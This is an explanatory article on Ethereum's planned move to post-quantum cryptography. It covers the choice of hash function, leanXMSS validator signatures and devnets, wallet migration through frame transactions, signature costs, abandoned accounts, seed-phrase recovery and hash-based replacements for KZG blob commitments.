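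Their confidence in Poseidon had already begun to weaken. *Exploring the Design Space for a Post-Quantum Public Key Registry* cites recent techniques for attacking algebraic hash functions as a reason not to rely only on Poseidon2. It also groups BLAKE3 with SHA-2 as "highly battle-tested", whereas the November recommendation rejected BLAKE3 because it had received too little public analysis. Both descriptions are partly justified. BLAKE3 appeared in 2020 and takes most of its design from BLAKE2, which specialists know well, but it scrambles data for only seven rounds, compared with at least ten in BLAKE2.

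SHA2-256 was a stronger rival, since clients already include it and ordinary computers run it faster than Keccak, but its safety margin is thinner than Keccak's. By 2024, researchers had found different inputs that produce the same output in a version with 31 of its 64 steps, almost half, while the comparable results for Keccak cover about a quarter of its rounds.

Danga reports a proving speed of about 2.2 million operations a second for BLAKE3 on a machine with 16 virtual processors, and a little over 500,000 for Keccak on "the hardware target". The first speed is roughly 4.4 times the second, but the machines may be different, so the ratio doesn't reliably show how much slower Keccak is to prove.

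With the current settings, checking a leanXMSS signature takes 122 hashes along the chains, 32 up the tree and about a dozen for the remaining steps. At 500,000 Keccak hashes a second, leanVM could handle at most about 3,000 signatures a second, or one slot's votes in a little over ten seconds on one machine. The real rate would be lower because the program does other work as well. Still, the upper limit is three times the 1,000 a second that leanVM managed with Poseidon, which suggests that Keccak needn't make the plan unworkable.

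Cryptured's *Ethereum Foundation backs Keccak for post-quantum work* (2026) stresses that the choice is still only a recommendation, and client developers have to agree before it becomes part of Ethereum. They need to decide before validators register new keys. A leanXMSS public key is the top of a hash tree, so if the hash function changed afterwards, every validator would have to build a new tree and register again.

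Validators could prepare for that by creating keys for two or three hash functions at the start. A registration would grow from 52 bytes to 104 or 156 bytes, and if one function failed, the network could switch to another without waiting for a million people and companies to return to their offline machines. The extra storage is trivial, but checking and maintaining software for several functions would take more effort, and the Foundation chose Keccak partly to avoid adding another hash function.

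### Two series of test networks

Developers have run post-quantum test networks since at least January 2026, when Drake said several client teams were taking part, according to Cryptonewz's *Ethereum Foundation makes post quantum security a top priority* (2026). Those networks belonged to the lean Ethereum project. The devnet that followed in November is a separate effort, although the two series share names, including pq-devnet-2.

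The lean networks tested the design one part at a time. The first got different clients to agree on blocks, and the next added leanXMSS signatures. *lean devnet 1 retrospective* records that the clients achieved that network's main goals but had trouble catching up after falling behind. The third network combined signatures into proofs. Its developers planned for only 400 validators because the software could then handle about 400 signatures a second, according to *Ethlambda*, a post by the client team LambdaClass. Later networks separated aggregators from other nodes and, from the spring, merged proofs, as the agenda for *Post-Quantum (PQ) Interop #30, March 11, 2026* sets out.

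Merging votes caused problems at first. After developers restarted the test network in late April, it stopped finalizing blocks after slot 110, although clients kept adding new ones. Both copies of a client called Ream crashed, and two other clients timed out while exchanging data with the node combining votes, according to *Post-Quantum (PQ) Interop #37, April 29, 2026*. Such failures are normal on a devnet, where they do much less harm than they would later. They show that separate teams can follow the same specification and still struggle to connect their software.

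The lean networks also used 3SF-mini, a simplified version of a new method of finalizing blocks, and many of their clients were written for the project. The networks could show that the cryptography worked, but they showed less about how Ethereum's existing clients would handle it.

The November series comes closer to answering that question. Its first devnet had 10,000 validators on 20 nodes, which would mean about 310 votes a slot on Ethereum's usual timetable. Developers collected performance data from only one client, Lighthouse, according to EconoTimes' *ethPandaOps Sets Dec. 8 Target for 65,536-Validator Ethereum Devnet* (2026). No detailed results seem to have appeared, and data from one client couldn't show whether the others kept up.

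ethPandaOps, a team that runs Ethereum test networks, planned a larger devnet for 8 December with 65,536 validators on 182 nodes. The specification names eight consensus clients: Lighthouse, Prysm, Nimbus, Teku, Lodestar, Grandine, ethlambda and Silver. The first six already run on the live network. This time, developers intend to collect data from all eight. All of the nodes would use Geth to process transactions, which makes the validators' side easier to study but won't uncover problems in other execution clients.

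| | Lean network for combining signatures | First November devnet | Planned for 8 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validators | 400 | 10,000 | 65,536 |
| Nodes | Not fixed in the plan | 20 | 182 |
| Main purpose | Measure the first combined signatures | Try post-quantum voting at a small scale | Compare clients under heavier load |

The larger devnet would have 2,048 validators vote in each slot, divided into between one and 16 committees. With 16 committees, each has 128 members and produces a small batch of votes, while a single committee's 2,048 votes all arrive together. Developers would run each arrangement for about 51 minutes to see where the network slows down. They also plan two variants that handle messages differently. In one, a node announces that it has data and sends it only when neighbouring nodes request it, which should save bandwidth by avoiding duplicate copies but adds a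 delay.

Even this test would handle only about a fifteenth of the votes the live network produces in a slot. On 3 December, developers still had to fix compatibility problems and collect missing measurements, so the start date could easily slip. The main result to watch is how long combined votes take to reach a proposer, particularly with large committees and small nodes. Short times would support Ethlabs' hope of protecting validators without first redesigning finality, since the devnet appears to keep Ethereum's current committees and voting periods.

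### Replacing the random draw

The devnet also has to replace a side benefit of BLS, which allows only one valid signature for any given key and message. When a validator proposes a block today, it signs a fixed message, and Ethereum mixes the signature into the random numbers that decide who will propose later blocks. Because only one signature is valid, the proposer can't try several and publish the one with the most favourable result.

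leanXMSS signatures don't have that property, because the software picks a random number each time it signs. A dishonest proposer could keep trying until it liked the result. The new devnet therefore pairs leanXMSS with a hash-based verifiable random function, which produces one unpredictable value that others can check.

*RANDAO Breaks at L*, by a contributor to Ethereum's research forum, describes one possible design. Validators would derive the value from the same secret as their leanXMSS key and commit to it in advance, then include in each block a short proof that they had computed it correctly. Ethereum could introduce this before retiring BLS, to avoid changing the signatures and the random draw in the same fork. But developers would have another proof to fit into the slot.

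### Registering a million new keys

A validator can't start using leanXMSS until other nodes know its new public key. *Exploring the Design Space for a Post-Quantum Public Key Registry* proposes letting existing validators register their keys well before they need them. The owner would approve the change with a signature from the withdrawal address and include a sample leanXMSS signature. Without the sample, a badly made key would go unnoticed until the old signatures stopped working.

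The proposal suggests a limit of 16 registrations per block, which would let a million validators register in just under nine days if every block were full. In practice people would put it off, so the proposal considers slightly higher rewards for those who act early and gradual penalties or removal for those who don't. The case for removal is that validators who can't sign valid votes are of no use to the network, and blocks would stop becoming final if more than a third of the stake failed to switch.

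One commenter raised a problem for staking pools. Many validators' withdrawal addresses belong to contracts, which have no private key to sign the registration. Developers would need to accept another form of approval, such as a transaction from the contract, but contracts that nobody can update might be unable to send one.

New validators face a separate obstacle because they join by sending ether to Ethereum's deposit contract, which accepts only 48-byte public keys and 96-byte signatures. A leanXMSS key is four bytes too long, and its signature, even in the smaller version, is more than ten times the accepted length. In August, developers drafted EIP-8394, which would create a deposit contract that accepts keys and signatures of different lengths. Unlock Blockchain describes it as an initial step, and it could go ahead before developers choose a final signature scheme.

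The draft also includes a switch for retiring BLS, which would apply only to new deposits. If developers used it before staking companies had updated their software, new validators might be unable to join, but the longer they waited, the more validators would join with BLS keys and have to change them later. Validators that had already joined would still need to register. Crowdfund Insider valued their staked ether at about $104 billion when it reported on the draft.

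## Moving wallets and contracts to new signatures

Ethereum can give validators a deadline for registering new keys and remove those who miss it. It has much less influence over the owners of its hundreds of millions of ordinary accounts, who must each approve the change with their existing key. Many owners open their wallets only a few times a year, and if an owner dies, the heirs may not know the account exists.

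If 200 million accounts each needed one transaction to switch, they would take up Ethereum's whole capacity for about 100 days at the early 2026 rate of roughly two million transactions a day. Many accounts hold too little to be worth the fee, so it matters most that the valuable ones move quickly. The Ethereum Foundation's post-quantum team expects account migration to continue for years after the core protocol is ready.

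### Which accounts are exposed

An Ethereum address contains only the last 20 bytes of the public key's Keccak-256 hash. The first outgoing transaction permanently reveals the key itself, because anyone can calculate a public key from an ECDSA signature and the message it signs. An ordinary transaction doesn't state who sent it, so Ethereum nodes calculate the public key and hash it to find the sender's address.

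| What the owner has done with the key | Who can learn the public key |
|---|---|
| Only received ether | Nobody |
| Sent a transaction on Ethereum | Everyone |
| Sent a transaction only on a rollup that uses the same addresses | Everyone |
| Only signed a message to log in to a website | The website, and anyone who obtains the signature |

A common precaution is therefore to move savings to an address that has never sent or signed anything. This would protect the savings from a quantum computer or a new mathematical attack, since both need the public key. The project's guide, *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum*, says users don't need to do anything yet, but it describes the work as of April, before the October warnings about AI.

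The protection lasts only until the owner spends. Suppose Alice moves 10 ether to a fresh address and then sends one to Bob. The payment reveals her public key, so the remaining nine are exposed again. She could send them to another fresh address at the same time, but she would have to do so with every payment. Even then, her key would be public for the seconds or minutes before a block included the transaction, which would matter if an attack could ever be completed in that time.

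Moving is also harder for people who hold more than ether, because they have to transfer each token separately and some positions can't move at all. A validator's owner, for example, can't change a withdrawal address after setting it, and would have to withdraw the stake and deposit it again.

*Native Ephemeral Key Rotation via Frame Transactions* proposes automating the repeated moves. A shared contract would record which key currently controls each account, and every transaction would name a replacement. The account would keep its address and assets, but each ECDSA key would stop controlling it as soon as the key's first signature exposed it. This could be a useful stopgap because ECDSA signatures are small and wallets already support them. It wouldn't help against an attack fast enough to work while a transaction was waiting, and owners would have to avoid signing anything else with their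 current key.

### How an account would choose its own signature

The main plan is to let accounts stop using ECDSA altogether. Buterin, lightclient and colleagues (2026), in *EIP-8141*, propose a new type of transaction that consists of up to 64 steps, called frames. (An EIP is an Ethereum Improvement Proposal, the standard format for suggesting a change.)

If Alice's account used a hash-based signature, her payment to Bob would need two frames. The first would run her account's own code to check the signature and approve or reject the transaction. This code could not move money or change records. If it approved the transaction, the second frame would send the ether. If developers later wrote code for a better signature scheme, Alice could adopt it without waiting for a hard fork.

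Using a frame transaction doesn't by itself protect an account, because an account with no code of its own gets a default check that still requires an ECDSA signature. Alice would have to choose between two ways to remove that requirement.

She could create a new account that has code from the start and no ECDSA key. This option is cleaner, but she would have to move everything to a new address. EconoTimes' *Ethereum's Quantum-Resistant Account Plan Needs Compatible Wallets* (2026) describes this route. It reported on 4 December that no live wallet yet supported leanSPHINCS, the hash-based scheme the Foundation is developing for users.

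Or she could keep her address and add code to it. Ordinary accounts have been able to use a contract's code since May 2025, but the original ECDSA key can still override it, so an attacker could bypass the new signature by forging the old one. Two further proposals would prevent this. EIP-8298 would let such an account become a full contract account, and EIP-8151 would then stop the old key from authenticating it. The second is necessary because many contracts check ECDSA signatures themselves. Some tokens let an owner authorise a transfer by signing a message, without sending a transaction.

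Developers began formally considering EIP-8141 for the Hegotá fork on 26 March, according to the research firm Four Pillars. By September they had scheduled it as one of the fork's two main features, alongside FOCIL. *H is for Hardness*, by the team behind Geth, Ethereum's most widely used execution client, supports the proposal and argues that developers should start early because users will take a long time to move.

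The two proposals for retiring old keys are less certain to be in the fork. *EIP-8081*, the official record of proposals for Hegotá, lists them as under consideration, not scheduled, although the Ethereum Foundation supported both in September. If developers left them out to save time, people could still protect themselves by moving to new accounts, but those who kept their addresses might wrongly believe they were safe.

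### Objections to frame transactions

Some developers think EIP-8141 is more complex than it needs to be. A contributor to its discussion thread asks why Ethereum shouldn't simply add new signature schemes from time to time and delete old ones. *Frame Transactions vs. SchemedTransactions for Post-Quantum Ethereum* proposes a competing design that works this way. Each transaction would carry a number identifying its signature scheme, with ECDSA and a lattice scheme called Falcon-512 among the first choices. Users wouldn't need contract accounts, and developers would have much less new code to check.

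That simplicity is valuable as AI models get better at finding bugs. But the design derives each address from the public key, as Ethereum does now, so a new key would mean a new address and users would have to move everything they own. Each later signature scheme would also need a hard fork. Frame transactions would be worth the extra complexity if people expected to change signatures more than once, which seems likely while confidence in different kinds of cryptography is shifting quickly.

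Another contributor to *EIP-8141* worries that if the companies that assemble blocks stopped supporting a signature scheme, owners who had chosen it could find it hard to get a transaction included, even one to change to another scheme.

Ethereum measures and charges for computation and data in units called gas, and a simple payment now uses 21,000. Under the draft EIP-8141, a node has to run an account's code before it knows whether anyone will pay for the work. To stop people from wasting nodes' time, the draft limits this check to 100,000 gas in the public pool of waiting transactions. A transaction whose check needs more would have to go privately to someone willing to include it.

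Checking the hash-based signatures available today exceeds that limit. Frame transactions alone would therefore let every account switch to these signatures, but not use them through the public pool. That makes Hegotá a weaker basis for Ethlabs' 2027 target than it first appears. Developers could raise the limit, at some risk of overloading nodes, or add a more efficient built-in check.

### The size and cost of new signatures

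The signature scheme planned for validators doesn't suit wallets. leanXMSS uses a separate one-time key for each 12-second slot, but people may want to sign several transactions in one slot, or use the same account on a phone and a laptop that don't share a record of which keys have been used.

SPHINCS+, the standard hash-based alternative, needs no records because it has an enormous supply of small keys, each of which can safely sign a few messages. The wallet picks a key unpredictably for each signature, so it is extremely unlikely to pick the same one too often. Signatures are large because each one must include a proof, through several layers of hash trees, that the small key belongs to the account's public key.

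Nicolas Consigny's *SPHINCS minus* proposed a lighter version in June 2026. It replaces the standard hash function with Keccak-256, which takes little gas to run in Ethereum contracts, and allows fewer signatures per key. Someone who signed 100 times a day for 50 years would make about 1.8 million signatures, far fewer than the 2⁶⁴ the standard version allows. Particle News reports that one variant has a 3,704-byte signature and takes about 127,000 gas to check. The scheme needs no change to Ethereum, because a contract can check the signature and another account can submit the transaction.

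| Signature | Size | Gas to check |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | 65 bytes | 2,800 |
| Lattice schemes | About 666 bytes for Falcon-512, or 2,420 for ML-DSA-44 | Roughly 150,000 to 200,000 |
| SPHINCS-, one variant | 3,704 bytes | About 127,000 |
| SPHINCS+, smallest standard version | 7,856 bytes | Depends on the contract |
| leanSPHINCS, combined with others | 96 bytes in the transaction, plus a shared proof | 3,000 |

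*EIP-8288* (Buterin and Coratger, 2026) estimates current proposals for hash-based signatures at 2,000 to 3,000 bytes and 150,000 to 200,000 gas, and lattice signatures at a similar cost. Lattice schemes also have long public keys, about 900 bytes for Falcon-512, which an account would have to store or send.

Ethereum charges for a signature's data as well as for checking it. EIP-8141's formula sets a minimum of 64 gas for each byte of a signature. A simple payment with an ECDSA signature would cost about 26,000 gas. With a 3,704-byte signature, the data alone would cost 237,000 gas and the whole payment about 256,000, roughly ten times as much. At that size, the minimum charge for data exceeds the ordinary charge for data and checking combined, so a faster check wouldn't save the user any gas.

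The size of a leanSPHINCS signature therefore matters, but estimates disagree. EconoTimes gives about 7,740 bytes, at least two and a half times the sizes that Buterin and Coratger give for hash-based proposals. The figures may refer to different settings, since designers can trade size against signing speed and the number of signatures per key. If sent on its own, a 7,740-byte signature would raise the gas needed for a simple payment to more than 500,000.

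Buterin prefers hash-based signatures but has left open the option of lattice-based ones later, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Backs Ethereum’s Hash-Based Quantum Security Plan* (2026). Falcon, a lattice-based scheme, is attractive for wallets mainly because its signatures are small, but combining hash-based signatures would remove most of that advantage.

### Combining users' signatures

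Under Buterin and Coratger's proposal, Alice's transaction would name only the signature scheme, the message and her public key, in 96 bytes. She would send the full signature alongside it. Nodes would check the signatures they received and, about once a second, replace them with a single proof that all were valid. The block builder would combine these proofs into one, and other nodes would reject the block if that proof failed.

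The full signatures would never enter the blockchain, and checking each one would cost 3,000 gas, close to what checking an ECDSA signature costs now. Developers would reuse leanVM, the proving software they are building for validators. This would save work but make wallets and validators depend on the same code.

FOCIL would also be easier to keep, since its short transaction lists could hold many more payments if signatures stayed outside them. But each list would need its own proof. Buterin and Coratger say such proofs all exceed 128 kilobytes, so 16 lists could add more than 2 megabytes per block.

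The design still needs work. It limits each bundle of transactions to 16 leanSPHINCS signatures, yet every node is supposed to send one bundle a second covering all its waiting transactions. At two million transactions a day, about 23 arrive each second. EconoTimes' *Ethereum's EIP-8288 Draft Omits leanPCS From Signature Plan* (2026) reported in November that the draft still listed its reference implementation as "TBD".

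The timing is unclear too. The September plan puts leanSPHINCS transactions in J*, the second fork after Hegotá. An older roadmap on the post-quantum team's website schedules built-in functions for checking post-quantum signatures for J*, but combining those signatures for M*, three forks later. If developers followed that order, early users would pay the full price of large signatures for several forks, giving them a good reason to put off switching.

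### What has to move separately

An account's new signature protects the assets that only that account controls. It doesn't change the contracts that hold other people's money, even if the account's owner helps run them.

How much work a contract needs depends on how it identifies its owner. Many contracts check only the calling address, so they need no changes if the owner keeps that address and adds a new signature. Others check an ECDSA signature in their own code and will accept only that kind until someone replaces the code. Under EIP-8151, they would stop recognising any owner who had retired the old key. That would be a minor inconvenience with a token that also accepts ordinary transfers, but it could lock up money in a contract with no other way to withdraw it.

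Some multi-signature wallets can call another contract to check a signature. Their members could each create a post-quantum account and then vote to make those accounts the wallet's new owners. Three members approving a payment with 3,704-byte signatures would send about 11 kilobytes of signatures and use roughly 380,000 gas just to check them. A wallet that needs approval from three of its five members can still make the switch if two lose their keys, but not if three do. These wallets often control far more than they hold, because many projects use them to change the code of contracts with thousands of users.

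Exchanges have staff who can carry out a migration, but their busiest wallets send payments all day, so those public keys are already known. Many custodians also split an ECDSA key among several machines, which can sign together without any of them holding the whole key. This depends on the same additive structure that lets Ethereum combine BLS votes. Hash-based signatures lack this structure, so custodians would need much slower methods or several complete signatures.

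Bridges need changes on two blockchains. A typical bridge locks tokens in a contract on Ethereum, issues equivalents on another chain, and releases the originals when a group of operators signs a message. If that contract still accepts ECDSA signatures, a forger could release the tokens even after every depositor has moved to a safer account. The two chains may also choose different signature schemes, which is why the Foundation's team wants shared standards for bridges, wallets and custodians. No large exchange or bridge seems to have published a detailed plan for the move.

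Companies that pay their users' fees would have a similar gap. The standard contract for them in the current draft of EIP-8141 still checks an ECDSA signature, so the sponsor's money could be at risk even if the user's account is safe.

Hardware wallets, small devices that keep a private key off internet-connected computers, may be too slow at producing the new signatures. Particle News reports that signing took 47.5 and 390 seconds in two of the SPHINCS- tests on Ledger devices. People might accept a 48-second wait for an occasional transfer from savings, but six and a half minutes would be impractical for most uses. Newer devices will presumably be faster, but many owners would have to buy one. Owners could instead type their seed phrase, the list of words from which a wallet derives its keys, into a computer, but they would lose much of the protection they bought the device for.

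### Accounts that never move

Some accounts will never switch, however good the tools are. The Foundation's post-quantum team estimates that abandoned accounts expose about 0.1% of Ethereum's supply, compared with roughly 5% of Bitcoin's. Ethereum has always used hashed addresses, while early Bitcoin payments often recorded the recipient's public key itself, including payments of about a million bitcoin that people attribute to Bitcoin's creator, Satoshi Nakamoto.

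That 0.1% would be about 120,000 ether, worth some $300 million at $2,450 each. It is probably a low estimate of what thieves could eventually take. Nobody can tell from the blockchain whether an owner has died or is just holding, and many living owners will miss the change. The figure also excludes the tokens and contracts that old keys control.

The team describes two main choices. The community could do nothing and let anyone who works out an old private key take the money, or freeze vulnerable accounts by refusing their ECDSA signatures after a certain date.

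Doing nothing keeps Ethereum's basic rule that a valid signature is enough to spend, and nobody has to decide which owners deserve protection. The team considers this much more viable for Ethereum than for Bitcoin because the sums are smaller. But it rewards whoever breaks the cryptography first, which could be a hostile government. Owners who couldn't move their funds because they spent years in hospital or prison would also lose them.

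Freezing would deny thieves the money, but it would also shut out honest owners who returned late. Developers and node operators would be deliberately disabling other people's property. A similar intervention split Ethereum's community in 2016. After a thief drained a large investment contract called the DAO, most of the community adopted a fork that moved the money to where investors could reclaim it, while opponents kept the original chain running as Ethereum Classic. Unlike that fork, which reversed one known theft, a freeze would affect millions of people before anyone had stolen from them.

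### Recovery with a seed phrase

Buterin's 2024 proposal, *How to hard-fork to save most users' funds in a quantum emergency*, would partly avoid that choice. It relies on the seed phrase. Most wallets hash this phrase to produce the private key, so a thief who has the key can't work out the phrase.

After undoing the thefts and switching off ordinary ECDSA transactions, developers would add transactions from contract accounts, if Ethereum didn't already have them. Owners would then recover their accounts with a STARK.

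The proof would show, without revealing the secret itself, that the owner knows a secret that gives the account's address after hashing with an approved method and the usual elliptic-curve calculation. It would also be tied to the new signature-checking code the owner chose, so nobody could reuse the proof to install different code. Because these proofs are large, someone could combine many owners' proofs into one before sending it to Ethereum.

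After the fork, owners of accounts with a seed phrase can use the proof to distinguish themselves from thieves who forge signatures. But the proof can't show which payments made before the fork were thefts. One reply to Buterin objected that nobody could tell thieves from real owners once signatures could be forged, an objection that applies better to those earlier payments. Undoing blocks also couldn't recover money that a thief had already exchanged for dollars or bitcoin. *Post-Quantum Threats to Ethereum Privacy* likewise considers forged signatures only partly repairable, because of doubts about who signed what and the drawbacks of undoing transactions.

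A careful thief might never trigger the fork. The Foundation's team thinks the first capable quantum computers might be used to attack a few valuable keys instead of breaking everyone's at once. A handful of large thefts could look like ordinary hacking, and by the time anyone recognized them as quantum attacks, months of later transactions could depend on the stolen ether.

Some owners couldn't prove they know a seed because they never had one. Geth has long let users create a private key directly from random numbers, and custodians whose machines share a key often never had a seed phrase either. People who lost their phrase but still have a device that can sign would also be unable to use the recovery process. Everyone else would have to learn it during a crisis, when criminals would be offering fake versions that ask for the same seed phrase.

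Developers could use the same proof without undoing any blocks. They could announce a date years ahead, stop accepting ECDSA signatures from exposed accounts after that date, and let owners or heirs with the seed phrase reclaim the money at any later time. This would be fairer than a permanent freeze and safer than leaving the accounts open, although owners without a seed phrase would still lose their funds if they missed the date.

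The recovery proof would also have to be ready before the date arrived. Wallets derive keys in several ways, and the proving software would need to support each of them and reject false claims, since one bug could let a stranger take over any account. In 2024, Buterin thought developers could start building it immediately. The Foundation's post-quantum team works on emergency preparedness, but the September plan doesn't assign a recovery proof to any fork.

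## Replacing the commitments that secure blobs

The safety of money on a rollup depends on secure signatures and on the data that the rollup posts to Ethereum in blobs. Nodes use KZG commitments to check that this data is available, and replacing those commitments requires a hard fork. Researchers have built a hash-based prototype, but it is still too slow for the number of blobs Ethereum's developers hope to support, and it is less developed than the new signatures for validators and wallets.

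### Why nodes sample blobs

Each blob holds 128 KiB of a rollup's compressed transaction record. Anyone with the record can calculate the rollup's balances and check its operator's work. Nodes delete blobs after about 18 days, which leaves plenty of time to copy them.

A dishonest operator might publish a commitment to the data but withhold the data. Until December 2025, nodes guarded against this by downloading every blob, and Ethereum allowed at most nine per block. The Fusaka fork then introduced data availability sampling, in which each node downloads only part of the data. Mustafa Al-Bassam, Alberto Sonnino and Buterin had popularised the idea in a 2018 paper, according to Neu's *Data Availability Sampling* (2022). Developers hoped to raise the limit to 72 blobs during 2026, according to *Block & Blob Propagation with PeerDAS*.

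Before nodes check the data, the software adds extra pieces using a method called Reed–Solomon encoding. Without them, most nodes would miss a small gap, because each checks only a few pieces. Suppose the data consists of the numbers 3 and 5. The software treats them as the heights of a straight line at positions 1 and 2, and extends the line to get 7 and 9 at positions 3 and 4. Any two of the four numbers are enough to redraw the line and recover the other two.

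Ethereum does the same with a more complicated curve, extending each blob from 4,096 numbers to 8,192 and cutting the result into 128 cells of 2 KiB. Cells in the same position across all the blobs in a block form a column, and each node downloads at least eight columns. An operator must withhold more than half of the columns to make the data unrecoverable, so a node has less than a 1 in 256 chance of finding all eight of its columns. A few nodes might be fooled, but not most of the network. With 72 blobs, a node would download about 1.2 megabytes instead of 9.4.

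### How a KZG commitment works

Sampling works only if nodes can tell that the pieces are genuine and that the extra ones fit the original data. KZG lets them check both, using a number, s, that nobody is supposed to know. The 2023 ceremony that created s had more than 140,000 contributions. Each participant mixed in a random number and was supposed to delete it afterward, so s stays secret if even one of them was honest. The ceremony published the points G, sG, s²G and so on, up to s⁴⁰⁹⁵G.

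A rollup commits to the polynomial 3 + 5x + 2x² by adding 3 copies of G, 5 of sG and 2 of s²G. The result is a single 48-byte point, however much data the polynomial holds.

Suppose the rollup wants to prove that the polynomial equals 10 when x is 1. Subtracting 10 leaves 2x² + 5x − 7, which factors into (x − 1)(2x + 7). The rollup commits to 2x + 7 in the same way, and the resulting point is the proof. A node uses a pairing to check that the two factors multiply correctly at s, without learning s. If the rollup claimed 11 instead, subtracting 11 would leave a polynomial that isn't divisible by x − 1, so the rollup would have no valid proof. A proof for a whole cell also takes 48 bytes.

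The commitment also guarantees that the extra pieces match the original data. Because the published points stop at s⁴⁰⁹⁵G, a rollup can only commit to a polynomial with at most 4,096 terms. All 8,192 numbers in the extended blob must lie on that polynomial, so an extra number that doesn't can't have a valid proof.

All of this fails if someone can reverse the curve, because they could then work out s and prove false values. Nodes might accept altered pieces, and validators might approve a block whose blobs nobody could reconstruct. Every blob uses the same s, so finding it once would undermine them all, whereas a thief has to work out each wallet's key separately.

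The harm would depend on the type of rollup. An optimistic rollup treats its operator's results as correct unless someone challenges them, usually within a week. Without the data, nobody could prepare a challenge, so a dishonest operator could take users' money. A zk-rollup sends Ethereum a SNARK proving that it processed its transactions correctly, so missing data wouldn't by itself let the operator steal. But users might be unable to prove what they owned, and then they couldn't withdraw it. Ether in ordinary Ethereum accounts would be safe in either case.

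### Using hashes instead

*LeanDA*, an August 2026 paper by Meng, Wagner and colleagues, describes and tests a replacement. A block builder extends the blobs as before, hashes every cell, and combines the hashes in trees until one remains. A node that downloads a column can recompute the hashes up the tree to confirm that the column belongs to the block.

A hash tree doesn't show that the extra pieces are correct, because a dishonest builder could make a valid tree from random numbers. The builder therefore adds a proof from leanVM, the system that would also combine validators' signatures.

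The proof works because half of an extended blob is enough to determine the rest. In the earlier example, the numbers at positions 1 and 3 give the line 2x + 1, and so do those at positions 2 and 4. If the builder changed the last number from 9 to 10, the second pair would give the line 2.5x instead. At x = 10, the two lines would have heights of 21 and 25, which would expose the error.

leanVM makes the same comparison at a random point, which comes from hashing the finished commitment. In the largest version tested, a badly encoded blob would pass with a probability of about 1 in 2¹³⁶.

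### What the hashes cost

| | KZG | Hash-based prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 48 bytes per blob | 32 bytes per blob, plus 32 bytes per block |
| Proof for one column of 14 blobs | 672 bytes | About 320 bytes |
| Proof that the extra pieces are correct | None needed | One leanVM proof per block, probably 150 to 250 KB |
| Who does the proving | Each rollup, before sending its blob | The block builder |

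The commitments and column proofs are no larger than today's, so the main drawbacks are the size of the leanVM proof and how long it takes to produce. Rosa Del Mar (2026) puts proofs about signatures at less than 256 KB, or about 150 KB with different settings. Proofs about blobs should be similar in size. Meng and colleagues found that the settings that shrink the proof also make it slower to produce.

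Such a proof makes sense only for blocks with many blobs. With nine blobs, a node's eight columns total about 150 KB, so the proof would at least double the amount the node downloads. With 72 blobs, the proof would add 13 to 22 per cent.

On a desktop computer with a 16-core Intel processor, the prototype proved at most 907 KiB of blob data a second. That test used 14 blobs of 620 KiB each, almost as much data as 72 of today's blobs, and the proof took nearly 10 seconds. The whole process, including encoding, transmission and checking, took about 14 seconds, longer than Ethereum's 12-second slot. A stronger server cut the total to 11 seconds.

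Even those totals are optimistic because they leave out delays as data passes from node to node. *PANDAS*, a 2025 proposal for distributing blobs faster, aims to finish sending and sampling them within the first four seconds of a slot. At the desktop's overall speed, that is enough time for only about 19 of today's blobs. Blob traffic already strains the network. *Block & Blob Propagation with PeerDAS* found that, after Fusaka, the number of blobs affected both how quickly blocks arrived and how many validators voted for them.

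Capacity might not rise smoothly either. leanVM pads its tables to fixed sizes, and proving slowed sharply when the researchers went from 14 blobs to 16.

These tests used Poseidon, but switching to Keccak-256 may slow the prototype less than expected. One Keccak operation takes in 136 bytes, so the largest test would need about 130,000 of them to hash its cells. At the Foundation's reported rate, leanVM could prove that many in under a third of a second. This estimate leaves out any extra work from combining Keccak with the encoding check, whose arithmetic suited Poseidon.

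### Replacing what KZG made easy

With KZG, each rollup computes its own commitment and proofs in a fraction of a second before sending a blob, and the builder only has to collect them. But in the prototype, the builder can't start the main proof until it has all the data.

Meng and colleagues want to try having each rollup prove its own blob, with the builder combining the results. They consider this worthwhile only if the proof and hashes take less bandwidth than the blob. For a 310 KiB blob, the proof would have to be smaller than about 278 KiB, which might be only just possible with leanVM. The bandwidth test seems too strict, since proving in advance could also save the builder several seconds when time is shortest. Larger blobs would make it easier to save bandwidth, but small rollups might struggle to fill them.

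Contracts would also lose a convenient way to check a single value in a blob against its KZG commitment, which they have been able to do since 2024 for 50,000 gas. Many zk-rollups use this check to show that their SNARK and their blob refer to the same transactions. With hashes, a rollup would probably have to hash the whole blob inside its own proof. The prototype includes a separate hash of each blob's original data, which the rollup could compare with its own.

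The designers did keep a property they call repairability. A node that has collected half of a blob can rebuild the missing cells and send them to other nodes, which can check them against the original commitment. This helps nodes eventually agree on whether data is available, even if the builder tries to confuse them. Meng and colleagues set aside two other post-quantum designs, FRIDA and ZODA, because they lack this property and would require major changes to the surrounding protocol.

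*Rethinking PeerDAS* (De Angelis, 2026) explores another design, based on FRI, a hash-based method for testing whether data fits a polynomial. Like the leanVM design, it would need no secret number and therefore no ceremony.

### How strong the security proof is

The prototype's cryptographic core has a computer-checked proof that a builder can't validly present two different values for the same piece, or a set of pieces that don't match any correctly encoded blob. According to *Formally Verified Security for PQ-DAS / leanDA*, a researcher wrote the argument and used AI extensively to translate it into Lean, a language for checking proofs.

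Both results assume that the hash function and proving system are secure. They cover an idealised version of the design, so a programming mistake could still break a real implementation. The computer-checked part also does not cover the sampling process.

The 1 in 2¹³⁶ figure overstates the guarantee because it applies only if the data is fixed before anyone knows the random point. An attacker can try many commitments and see which point each one produces. For an attacker who computes 2⁶⁴ hashes, the proof guarantees only that the chance of success is below about 1 in 2³⁶, or 1 in 69 billion. Bitcoin's miners compute 2⁶⁴ hashes in a fraction of a second, so cryptographers would want a much wider margin.

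No one has shown that the real design is this weak, and the gap may come from the method of proof. A reply in the same discussion suggests testing two random points instead of one. By the proof's formula, this would reduce the risk from the encoding check to about 1 in 2¹⁰⁴, but the builder would have to do more work. On 24 November, a post titled *Post-quantum DAS with improved provable security* appeared on ethresear.ch, Ethereum's research forum, so researchers are still revising the design.

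### Why zk-rollups need two upgrades

New blob commitments wouldn't fully protect zk-rollups, because many also use elliptic curves in their own proofs. These rollups often begin with a STARK, which relies on hashes but can be hundreds of kilobytes long. To save money, they then produce a second proof that the STARK is valid, usually with a system called Groth16. This proof is only about 256 bytes, but it relies on an elliptic curve. Slides from the Ethereum Foundation describe the STARKs as safe from quantum computers and the Groth16 proofs as vulnerable.

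A forged outer proof could make Ethereum accept a false result even if the STARK system were secure. Many of these outer proofs use BN254, the curve the Foundation now advises treating as insecure, so the threat doesn't come only from quantum computers.

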